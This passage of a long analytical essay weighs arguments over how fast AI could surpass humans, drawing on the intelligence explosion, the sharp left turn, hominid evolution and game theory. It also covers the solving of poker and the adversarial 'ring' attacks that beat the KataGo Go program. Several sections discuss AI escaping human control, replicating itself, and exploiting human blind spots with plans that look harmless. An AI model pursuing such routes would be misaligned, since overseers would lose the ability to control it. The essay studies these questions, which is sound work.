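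Suppose the first improvement adds one unit of ability and each improvement makes possible another that is k times as large. If k is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth improvement is more than 100 times as large as the first. Yudkowsky calls this process an intelligence fizzle when k is below one, and intelligence combustion when k is slightly above one, as it seems to be for the world economy. He reserves the term intelligence explosion for when k is far above one and little time passes between improvements.

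He thinks hominid evolution counts against the fizzle. If each improvement in thinking were much harder than the last, evolution should have taken longer to produce each one. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. He admits these are arbitrary markers in the fossil record. Nobody knows how much cleverer each was than the one before, so the dates can rule out only very steep diminishing returns.

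He infers more from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, selection should favour a smaller brain and free the saved energy for, say, the immune system. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that greater efficiency must have made additional brain tissue more worth having, just as cheaper lighting can increase people's total spending on light.

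The lack of any other species close to humans in intelligence also needs explaining. By contrast, many species use poison, and none has driven out the rest with far better poison. If progress in thinking slowed as a species advanced, our ancestors' rivals should have had time to nearly catch up. Chimpanzees, for example, might have acquired a simple form of language while hominids were still evolving grammar. But only humans have language, and the human brain looks much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that a fairly small number of changes gave humans their advantage.

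This evidence has limits, some of which Yudkowsky points out. The energy argument shows that better brains helped hominids leave descendants, but not how much better those hominids thought. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and human braincases have shrunk since the Pleistocene, so the benefit of a larger brain may have levelled off. And all the evidence comes from minds at or below the human level. To extend it beyond that level, Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason for improvement to become sharply harder just past the point humans happened to reach. Human minds also have obvious weaknesses. For example, most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

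In his final step, he argues that humans invented farming, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to make itself larger or faster. If so, human history would understate what an AI could do, but only if AI designs are about as easy to improve as hominid brains were, and we can't learn that from fossils.

### The sharp left turn

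Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, predicted in 2022 that some AI system would take a "sharp left turn", meaning that it would start to work very well in fields far from anything it trained on, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. His prediction does not depend on the AI improving itself. Humans reached the Moon with minds that evolution had shaped for other tasks, without many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. The machines they have built now fly far faster and higher than any animal and carry far heavier cargo.

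Soares thinks this happens because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and a system that learns enough of those lessons can apply them almost anywhere. He also fears that the goals its developers trained into it would not carry over in the same way. For example, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans invented contraception. His fear about goals bears on whether an AI would oppose us, but only the spread of its abilities determines whether its strategies would be new to us.

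He lists the usual objections, including that natural selection is unintelligent and that human success came from culture, and then declines to argue the point. His essay therefore supports the claim that AI will repeat the human jump with a plausible mechanism and one example. Christiano, Pope and Hanson each give a reason why that example might not apply to AI.

### Many small innovations

The Greenland kayak rudder took fifty years and many contributors to develop, and Hanson thinks most of human power accumulated in much the same way. If he is right, there was no decisive improvement in the human mind for an AI to repeat, and no single AI is likely to get far ahead of everyone else through one insight. AI systems would instead join the world economy and contribute a growing share of its innovations.

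Yudkowsky replies that accumulation depends on individual ability. Even if people could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also thinks humans pool their abilities badly. Speech is a slow way to pass on what one knows, every scientist spends years learning what others have already learned, and most people aren't scientists. Garry Kasparov once won a chess match against a worldwide team that chose its moves by vote. Voting may be a poor way to combine chess players, but part of Yudkowsky's point is that humans have few good ways to combine minds.

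Even if Hanson is entirely right about the past, his view gives only limited reassurance about AI. A spear was as dangerous to a mammoth whether one genius or a hundred generations had perfected it. If innovations come in small pieces, a large number of AI systems could produce the pieces. Hanson's view does make it less likely that one AI will have methods no other AI can match. Without such a gap, people could defend themselves with systems nearly as good as an attacker's, but they would be relying on those systems. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson has predicted that an economy with machine intelligence might take between a month and a year to double. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and most countries take longer than a year to pass a law.

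### What evolution was selecting for

A breeder who selects horses for pulling ploughs may find that one line happens to race very well. The improvement looks sudden to anyone measuring racing speed. A breeder who had selected for speed from the start would have seen speed rise a little each year.

Christiano explains the difference between chimpanzees and humans in a similar way. Chimpanzees evolved to succeed as chimpanzees, which has little to do with technology, science or accumulating culture, so it isn't surprising if a few simple changes could make them much better at those things. Evolution can't favor a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage. If a simple change would make AI much more useful, they should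 find it early. Since a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, an AI nearly as powerful as the first superintelligence should have transformed the world before that superintelligence arrived.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* accepts that chimpanzees may lack culture because evolution did not select for it, but suggests that culture may instead be of little use to animals that copy badly. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. On average, the skill then passes through 1/(1 − p) holders before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 holders at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. The benefit of copying therefore rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Culture could then have taken off abruptly even if evolution had been selecting for it all along, and AI might meet a similar threshold. The essay roughly estimates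 a 45 per cent chance that the lack of selection is the main explanation and a 40 per cent chance that culture's low usefulness is.

Developers may also overlook simple improvements for a long time. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critique of early versions, in 1969. Developers also don't choose a modern network's abilities directly. They train the network until it scores well on tasks they can measure, and hope the resulting skills extend to tasks they can't. If the abilities that matter most are by-products of that training, developers are closer to the breeder of plough horses than Christiano assumes. The essay gives a probability of only 30 per cent to the claim that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change.

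One point in the same essay favours Christiano. Buyers reward partial success in AI more than natural selection usually does. People can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so a system that does most of a job well is already worth money. An animal has to do everything for itself, and it soon dies if it lacks some of the abilities it needs to survive.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano in 2021 that chimpanzees share nearly all of our brain's design but have not gone a tenth of the way to the Moon. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans show that a small addition to a design can produce very wide abilities. That seems right, but it leaves open whether developers would find such an addition late and all at once, or early, in a crude form that they then improved. Christiano's argument therefore makes an abrupt jump less likely but doesn't rule one out.

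### Whether culture's gain can happen twice

Pope tries to explain the whole human jump in capability with arithmetic. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. In the same time, natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. Most animals pass on almost none of what they learn, but humans pass on some of it through culture. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

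The figures are rough, because they assume that one adjustment to a brain is worth about as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks a brain's adjustment is probably worth more. His conclusion depends mainly on the waste having been enormous. AI developers waste nothing comparable, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, so a new technique could not produce a billionfold gain by eliminating waste. When researchers tried nesting one learning process inside another, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and later work found that the inner process was hardly needed.

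Pope thinks AI might improve very fast if AI systems do AI research, or if they collect their own scientific data faster than human scientists can. But he argues that human evolution isn't evidence for either mechanism, so each has to be supported by separate evidence.

Yudkowsky considered a version of this objection in 2013. He was willing to believe that humans crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, but not that they were already far beyond it. AI copies that could pass complete skills to one another might be as far ahead of human culture as human culture is ahead of having no culture. The printing press came long after speech and writing, and large gains still followed, which suggests that better ways of passing on knowledge can keep helping. Yudkowsky also notes that going from no accumulation to a little may be worth far more than going from a little to nearly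 perfect, which would weaken this reply.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, argues that passing knowledge on is only part of what humans acquired. Progress also requires someone to generate ideas, select the good ones, and build on them without limit. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell when an idea makes sense and that judgement improves with practice.

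Computers can do something similar where an outside check exists. A chess program can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who won, and a program can verify every step of a formal proof. Military strategy, business and philosophy have no such automatic check. Byrnes therefore thinks Pope has the comparison backwards. Language models have absorbed what humans know, but he thought the ones publicly available when he wrote could not, to any significant degree, permanently discard their own mistakes and build on what remained. In his view, an AI that could do so in every field would be going through something like the human transition, which is still to come. He expects it to be more gradual than a single training run.

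If he is right, Pope's arithmetic explains why humans pulled ahead of other animals but not why they are still accelerating. The human brain has changed little in 100,000 years, yet in that time humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. But Byrnes's reply also means that the fossil record has little to add, because the argument is now about the ability to select and accumulate ideas, which researchers can test directly in AI systems.

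### Where AI differs from early humans

Early humans had to work out every technique themselves or learn it from someone nearby, whereas AI systems start with much of what humanity has written down. A system that has already absorbed this knowledge can't leap ahead by absorbing it again, which makes one kind of jump less likely. But it also starts at the frontier of that knowledge. Franklin's men starved because they lacked the Netsilik's knowledge. An AI might know in outline how the Netsilik, the whalers and the navy surgeons each solved the problem, and new strategies often come from combining methods when no single person knows all of them.

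Copies of an AI can also share what they learn far more completely than people can. A human expert takes decades to train and can then pass on only part of that expertise. Once one copy of an AI has acquired a skill, its developers can give it to every other copy. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots, and extra copies don't help when they all make the same mistake. A million copies may therefore be much less useful than a million different people for generating ideas nobody has had.

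The difference that helps humans most is that we can watch AI systems and change them. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and instead tells a story about a designer, Ev, who plans the human brain in full detail 100,000 years ago. She gives it drives such as hunger and a taste for sugar, tests it in Africa and then goes away. When she comes back, she finds ice cream, video games and the contraceptive pill. Even complete knowledge of the brain would not have let her list what its owners would go on to do. The story illustrates how a designer could understand correctly how an AI works and still fail to foresee its options.

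Evolution did not supervise early humans as they learned. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* treats this as the important part of the human case, since it means the danger depends on how closely anyone supervises the learning. Developers could check an AI's work every day, test it before release and stop it when it did something unexpected, none of which the prey of early humans could do. Byrnes is not much reassured. An AI that runs a company has to keep working out new things in new situations, so nobody can test all of its behaviour in advance, and he doubts that people will stay involved at every step.

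How much supervision helps depends on speed. Yudkowsky's nuclear example shows this better than the hominids do. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k (the average number of new fissions each fission caused) was 1.0006. A small fraction of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. The physicists shut it down after 28 minutes, when it had doubled 14 times and grown about 16,000-fold. If all the neutrons had appeared immediately, the same k would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds, too little time for anyone to reach a control rod. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, also knew beforehand roughly when the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, so people might watch closely and still not know when to stop.

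### AI that evolves

Yudkowsky and his critics mostly treat evolution as the process that made humans, but AI systems might also evolve. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and countries would favour systems that seek influence and look after their own interests, since those would spread at the expense of the rest. The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and his co-authors discussed evolving AI in a 2026 paper in *PNAS*.

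The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that the results of selection can differ greatly depending on who does the selecting. Farmers bred wolves and wild cattle into docile animals by choosing which ones reproduced. Companies likewise decide which AI systems to copy, and they have reasons to prefer obedient ones, so the process looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that escaped human control and reproduced by themselves could be very dangerous. They therefore disagree with Hendrycks largely about whether people would keep control of the copying.

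If people lost that control, AI could adapt much faster than the hunted elephants did. The elephants needed about 330 years to become two standard deviations warier, partly because offspring inherited only 30 per cent of their parents' advantage. Exact copies of a program would inherit all of it. Under the same selection, a population of programs would change as much in four generations, or about a month if a generation took a week. But exact copying creates no new variants, so something else would have to supply them.

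Unlike bacteria, such programs could also plan their way past defences that hold against random mutation. Humans have fought opponents that reproduce very quickly and opponents that plan, but never one that does both.

### How fast AI is advancing AI research

If AI systems were already accumulating knowledge faster than people, AI research would be a natural place to look for the effect. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in its R&D Automation Index that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures who does the work, not how much anyone learns from it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published the same month, Anthropic found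 no sustained twofold acceleration.

The two findings are easy to reconcile. Suppose Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. The work would then take 74 per cent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, Claude would have to do half the work to double the pace. The true speedup might be lower, because people need time to supervise and experiments have to wait for computers, or higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

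Anthropic's figures therefore don't show AI outpacing human researchers as culture outpaced genes. Pope's estimate for culture was a factor of 100,000, while Anthropic had not found a sustained factor of two. The figures do show the share of work led by AI rising very quickly, and another six months with the same increase would take it past half. But two readings are too few to establish a trend, and the remaining work may be harder to hand over than the first quarter was. Some of it probably consists of deciding which questions are worth asking and which results to believe, and Byrnes thinks this kind of judgement let humans keep building on what they knew.

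## Unbeatable strategies in games with fixed rules

Even if AI improved its methods much faster than people improve theirs, it might find no method that works against every reply from an opponent who plans. In war or business, nobody can say for certain whether such a method exists. In a game, the rules fix what each player may do and who has won, so mathematicians can define an unbeatable strategy exactly, and for some games they can compute one.

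### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The game can be written as a table A, with the first player's strategies as rows, the second player's as columns, and the first player's winnings in each cell. Either player may choose at random, the first picking rows with probabilities p and the second picking columns with probabilities q. The first player's average winnings are then pᵀAq, the sum of all the cells after each is multiplied by the chance that play lands on it.

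A cautious first player works out how little each possible p would earn against the most damaging reply, and picks the p whose worst case is best. A cautious second player does the same from the other side. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that both arrive at the same number, v:

max over p [ min over q (pᵀAq) ] = min over q [ max over p (pᵀAq) ] = v

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least v on average, even against an opponent who knows it in advance, and no other strategy guarantees more.

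In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses each move at random a third of the time will, on average, win, lose and tie equally often against rock, paper, scissors or any mixture of the three. No opponent can do better than break even on average. By contrast, someone who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each will lose on average to an opponent who always plays paper. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the average loss is ½ − ¼, or ¼, per round.

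But the equilibrium strategy never averages more than zero either, even against a child who plays rock every time. Always playing paper would beat that child every round, so the equilibrium strategy is unbeatable but not dominant. To exploit the child's habit, a player has to give up the equilibrium and risk losing to someone who plays scissors.

The value is zero in every zero-sum game that treats both players alike. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives the formal condition, A = −Aᵀ, which means that swapping the players reverses the result. If a strategy guaranteed more than zero, both players could use it and both would win, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. So a superintelligence could not expect to profit at rock-paper-scissors against a person who secretly rolled a die to choose each move. In any such game, it would have an advantage only if its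 opponent didn't know the equilibrium strategy or couldn't carry it out.

The theorem also applies only when there are two players with completely opposed interests and a full list of their strategies. With three players, two can combine against the third. If a player has a move that isn't on the list, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Most human conflicts meet none of these conditions.

### How calculation ended an arms race in poker

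Poker is much closer to real conflict than rock-paper-scissors because players hide information and bluff. Suppose there are 2 chips in the pot and a player bets 1 more, either with a winning hand or as a bluff. An opponent who calls wins 3 chips from a bluff and loses 1 otherwise. If a fraction b of the bets are bluffs, calling earns 3b − (1 − b) chips on average, which is zero when b is one quarter. At that fraction, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding and has nothing to exploit. The opponent should always fold if the player bluffs less often and always call if the player bluffs more often.

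A full game involves a huge number of such decisions, and each affects the others. Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Two players each hold two private cards, share a set of face-up cards, and bet in fixed amounts. The game has about 319 trillion decision points. Researchers began entering programs for it in an annual competition in 2006, and each year's best programs beat the previous year's. One program narrowly lost a match to professionals in 2007 and narrowly won another in 2008.

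This arms race gave a misleading picture of how exploitable the programs were. When researchers found a way to calculate how much a perfect opponent could win from each program, the amounts differed widely even among programs with nearly equal results against one another. A program could lead the competition because no rival had found its weakness.

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented an essentially unbeatable strategy for this game. To find it, a program played both sides and kept a running total, at every decision point, of how much better each alternative would have done than its actual play. The researchers call this total "regret". The program then chose actions in proportion to their regret. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who keeps losing to paper builds up regret for not having played scissors and plays it more, until the opponent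 builds up regret for not having played rock. Over many rounds, each player's average approaches a third of each move.

The new version of this method never let an action's regret fall below zero. The program could therefore start using an action that had long done badly as soon as it became useful, without first having to offset a large negative total. The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and made 1,579 passes through the game.

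The result is not quite perfect, because a flawless opponent could win an average of 0.000986 big blinds per game, where a big blind is the unit of the stakes. To judge whether that mattered, Bowling and colleagues imagined such an opponent playing 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those roughly 61 million games, the opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but luck would typically shift the total by about 39,000 in either direction. The opponent would therefore still have about a one-in-twenty chance of being behind at the end. For this reason, the researchers call the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the strategy covers play from the start of the game, but not every position that bad play might reach.

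Like perfect tic-tac-toe play, the solution holds against every counter-move. The team put the program, Cepheus, on a website where visitors could play it and inspect its strategy. Publishing the strategy did not weaken it, though publication would have weakened a trick like the Q*bert bug. Unlike the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, Cepheus also won, because people make many poker decisions that are bad even against an equilibrium strategy. Among visitors who had played at least 500 games, it beat even the most successful fifth by about 0.087 big blinds per game, more than the 0.05 that professionals commonly aim to win from weaker players.

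Most of the strategy makes sense to a poker player. It confirms that the dealer has an advantage, of about 0.088 big blinds per game, and that a player should almost never open by just matching the other's bet. But it contradicts some expert habits. Some strong players make the last allowed raise of the first round with many hands, while the program almost never does when it is the dealer, even with two aces. These are grade-two discoveries, since anyone can adopt them after seeing the numbers.

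Seventeen years earlier, two researchers in the field had underestimated what calculation could do and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve games as large as full-scale poker. Still, the method has to work through the whole game, and Go has approximately 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate an equilibrium this way. Go programs therefore have to learn to play well without any guarantee that they are unbeatable.

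### Ladders and cycles

The usual way to learn without a guarantee is self-play, in which a program practises against its latest version and keeps whatever wins. This works if a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock would learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, so each version would beat the last but the program would get no better overall.

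*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a skill rating, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the result. In the cyclic part, as in rock-paper-scissors, each player's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others.

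Suppose Ann beats Bob by 3 points, Bob beats Cat by 3 points, and Ann and Cat tie. Each player's rating is their average result against all three players, counting a tie with themselves. Ann's rating is (0 + 3 + 0)/3, or 1, Bob's is 0, and Cat's is −1. Based on ratings alone, Ann should beat Bob by 1, Bob should beat Cat by 1, and Ann should beat Cat by 2. But Ann does 2 points better than expected against Bob, Bob does 2 better against Cat, and Cat does 2 better against Ann. The game therefore combines a ladder with steps of 1 and a cycle of strength 2, and the cycle has the larger effect.

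The answer depends on which players are in the sample. If Cat had never played, Ann would simply look better than Bob. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a strategy that seems inferior may belong to a cycle nobody has fully seen, just as rock would seem inferior to someone who had never heard of scissors.

Cycles can arise even when players have equal skill and resources. In the game of Colonel Blotto, two commanders secretly divide equal armies among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. With six units and three battlefields, a division of 1-3-2 beats 3-2-1 on two battlefields. In the same way, 2-1-3 beats 1-3-2, and 3-2-1 beats 2-1-3. A cleverer commander can gain an advantage here only by predicting the other's division.

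### Whether conflict is shaped like a spinning top

If most games were like Blotto, a superintelligence could not simply become better than everyone else. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that the games people actually play are different. They compare these games to a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of cycles, in which strategies beat one another in a circle. At the bottom are the few strategies that lose to almost everything. In the middle, many strategies form cycles. Near the top, cycles become rare, and the better player usually wins whatever their style.

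"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can have extremely long cycles of strategies at middling skill levels, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In a long game, players can use their early moves as a code. Each strategy in the proof signals an identity number, reads its opponent's number, looks up which of the two is supposed to win, and then plays to win or lose accordingly. The lookup table can specify any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle that passes through every strategy. Go leaves enough room for at least 1,000 bits of this signalling, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof is sound, but nobody trying to win would play these strategies, and the claim that cycles shrink as skill increases needs other evidence.

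For that evidence, the researchers sampled about 1,000 strategies per game, mostly by running search programs at different depths, including some that tried to lose. They put the strategies that an equilibrium would use in the top layer, then repeated the process with the remaining strategies to form each lower layer. In games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board, the middle layers contained the most strategies. In Blotto, the layers kept growing towards the top, because better play requires mixing more plans.

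If human conflict were shaped like the top, most human strategy would probably sit in the wide middle, where a side can win by choosing the right counter to a particular opponent. Few such counters would work against a superintelligence near the tip. It would win through skill alone, so looking for an unusual style to beat it would be mostly futile. If conflict were more like Blotto, no single plan would be best, and a weaker planner with equal forces could protect itself by being unpredictable.

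Nobody knows which picture is more accurate. Drawing the shape for 1,000 strategies requires the results of about 500,000 pairings, and wars can't be replayed with one side's plan changed. Wars can also have more than two parties, and both sides can lose. The sample of games may be biased too, because Czarnecki and colleagues chose games that people enjoy. They suggest that people enjoy these games because practice brings progress and many styles are worth trying, but people don't choose their wars for those reasons.

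### What AlphaGo and AlphaZero found

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Move 37 of the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. But commentators could soon see the move's purpose as the game continued, so it is a grade-two move.

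AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaZero started from the rules alone and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search then explores the promising moves several steps ahead, and training adjusts the network's estimates to match the search results and the game's outcome. Since AlphaZero never saw a human game, any resemblance between its play and ours must come from the game itself or from how its designers built it.

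McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. They tested whether a simple formula could recover concepts such as king safety and piece mobility from the network's internal activity. Many could be recovered, often more accurately than from the raw position, so the network was computing something closely related to them. Early in training, the network's evaluation of a position depended mostly on who had more pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later, much as human beginners learn to count pieces before they notice subtler advantages.

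Human concepts only partly explained the network's activity, and its development did not follow the history of human chess. The method also shows only that the network contains information about these concepts, not that it uses the information to choose moves. Even so, a system with no human examples arrived at much of what people had worked out over centuries, which suggests that some good strategy comes from the game itself rather than from how people think.

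Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that underlay its plans. They kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. Then they showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating these patterns. In one, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting was. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's choices, the grandmasters found more of its moves in new positions than they had before.

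This is good evidence that some of AlphaZero's knowledge was new to people and that they could learn it. It doesn't show whether they could learn all of it, because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another program could not learn, and their method finds only concepts that the network represents fairly simply. Any knowledge too complicated for people would probably have been filtered out before a grandmaster saw it. Four players are also a small sample, and practice on similar positions might have helped them a little even without the new concepts.

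### Whether Go programs mostly confirmed human strategy

Some sceptics hold that Go programs mostly confirmed what human players already knew. McGrath's results for chess give this view some support. A program can also be far stronger than any human while sharing most of human strategy, because much of its strength comes from making fewer mistakes. Suppose a program agreed with a professional on nine moves in ten. In a game where each side makes 125 moves, they would differ about 12 times, and a small gain each time could be enough for the program to win nearly every game.

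Even with a large overlap, the differences could still matter. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to help judge the decisions. After such programs appeared, human decisions seemed to improve, and the improvement went along with more moves that were new to the historical record. In *Unleashing human potential*, Shin interprets this as players breaking away from traditional strategies.

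One explanation is that players memorised the programs' favourite openings. A program would rate moves like its own highly, and those moves would count as new the first time a human played them. The study can't fully distinguish learning new principles from copying new moves. Either way, professionals had been neglecting good options despite centuries of accumulated theory. If the programs had only confirmed human strategy, players would have had little reason to change.

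The sceptics are therefore right about most of the content, but wrong if they mean that nothing was added. People also had unusually good conditions for discovering strategy in Go, because its rules are short and stable, games are quick, and thousands of experts compare results. In a field without those advantages, the gap between human practice and the best available strategy could be much larger, though we can't tell from the Go record how much larger.

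### An amateurish strategy that beats a superhuman program

By 2022 KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, was far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it had trained by self-play, and players had been studying with it for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how the copy's network would respond in any position. It learned to exploit KataGo's particular weaknesses, whether or not this made it good at Go.

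The first successful attack led KataGo to end the game while it was behind on points. The attack worked when KataGo played without looking ahead, but a simple patch stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the attacker captured the whole ring, often until one move before.

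A visit is one step of the search a Go program performs before choosing a move. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97 per cent of games against it. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent.

The attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attacker. Such cycles should be rare among strong players if Go is shaped like a spinning top, and Wang and colleagues present this one as evidence against that claim. The cycle could still fit the spinning-top shape if KataGo is near the top by its average results but much further down by its worst case, as some of the poker programs were. In that case the tip may still be narrow, but an impressive winning record doesn't prove that a program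 has reached it.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used similar attacks against several strong programs.

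This is encouraging for anyone worried about superintelligence, because it shows that a system can be far better than humans on average and still lose to a simple plan that exploits a blind spot. But another program found this plan, which humans had not discovered in years of play. The program used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The attackers could also practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo and lose as often as they liked. People would have a much worse chance against an AI that kept its workings secret and learned between attempts.

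The Go attack shows that a program with little general skill can defeat an expert by making moves that look harmless to that expert. An AI might find a comparable blind spot in people, and its plan might look like incompetence until it was too late to respond. The attack doesn't show that people have such a blind spot, since even amateurs see through it.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of repair more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

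The first repair was the developer's own, which more than doubled KataGo's training on ring positions. For the second, the researchers alternated over nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a new program with a different type of neural network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, which might explain why it misjudged a large ring. The new program used a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. New attacks beat all three repairs.

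| Repair | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
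| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped somewhat. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attack almost stopped working when the defender searched further. Blocking any one fixed attack was easy, but each defence covered little beyond the attacks it had been trained on. To a human, the new rings differed only slightly from the old ones. A novice can defend against all of them after hearing the trick explained in a sentence or two, but training on many examples did not teach KataGo the general idea.

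Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely faces strange play, so it can keep a bad rule for judging rings as long as its copies share that rule. They suggest training against a much wider range of attackers, or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium, like those that worked in poker. Either might work, and the results don't show that a secure Go program is impossible. But KataGo became highly skilled without becoming secure, even though Go has simple rules and no hidden information.

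### Which grades of strategy games have shown

Games give plenty of evidence for grade one, the better use of known strategies. Chess and Go programs get much of their strength from applying familiar ideas with fewer mistakes, and the poker strategy beat human visitors largely because they made errors that it did not.

Grade two is also well established. Move 37, the new chess concepts that grandmasters learned and the ring attack on KataGo were all unfamiliar to people, but people could understand them after seeing them. In each case humans learned from the machine within a few years, sometimes after a handful of examples. But Lee Sedol could make use of move 37 afterwards only because he could still play Go after losing the game.

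There is no clear case of grade three, a strategy that people could not recognise as working. Fixed rules make such a case hard to find because players can test a plan that looks senseless by playing it and seeing who wins. They also already know all the rules, so a chess move can't depend on unknown physics the way the air conditioner did.

People may be unable to take in the whole of a game strategy. Anyone can look up what the poker solution does with a pair of twos, but the solution covers trillions of situations, and no one could read through them and conclude that it is nearly unbeatable. Bowling and colleagues needed a computer to establish that. Computers have also worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, including forced wins more than 500 moves long in which strong players can't see the purpose of most moves. People accept these strategies because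 a program has checked every reply under rules that everyone knows, but outside games nobody has a complete list of replies to check.

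## Solutions that use what the rules left out

Chess and poker have complete lists of legal moves because people wrote the rules, but most situations have no such list. Yudkowsky calls a situation a rich domain if it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and if what we know about how it works doesn't let us easily prove that some outcome is out of reach.

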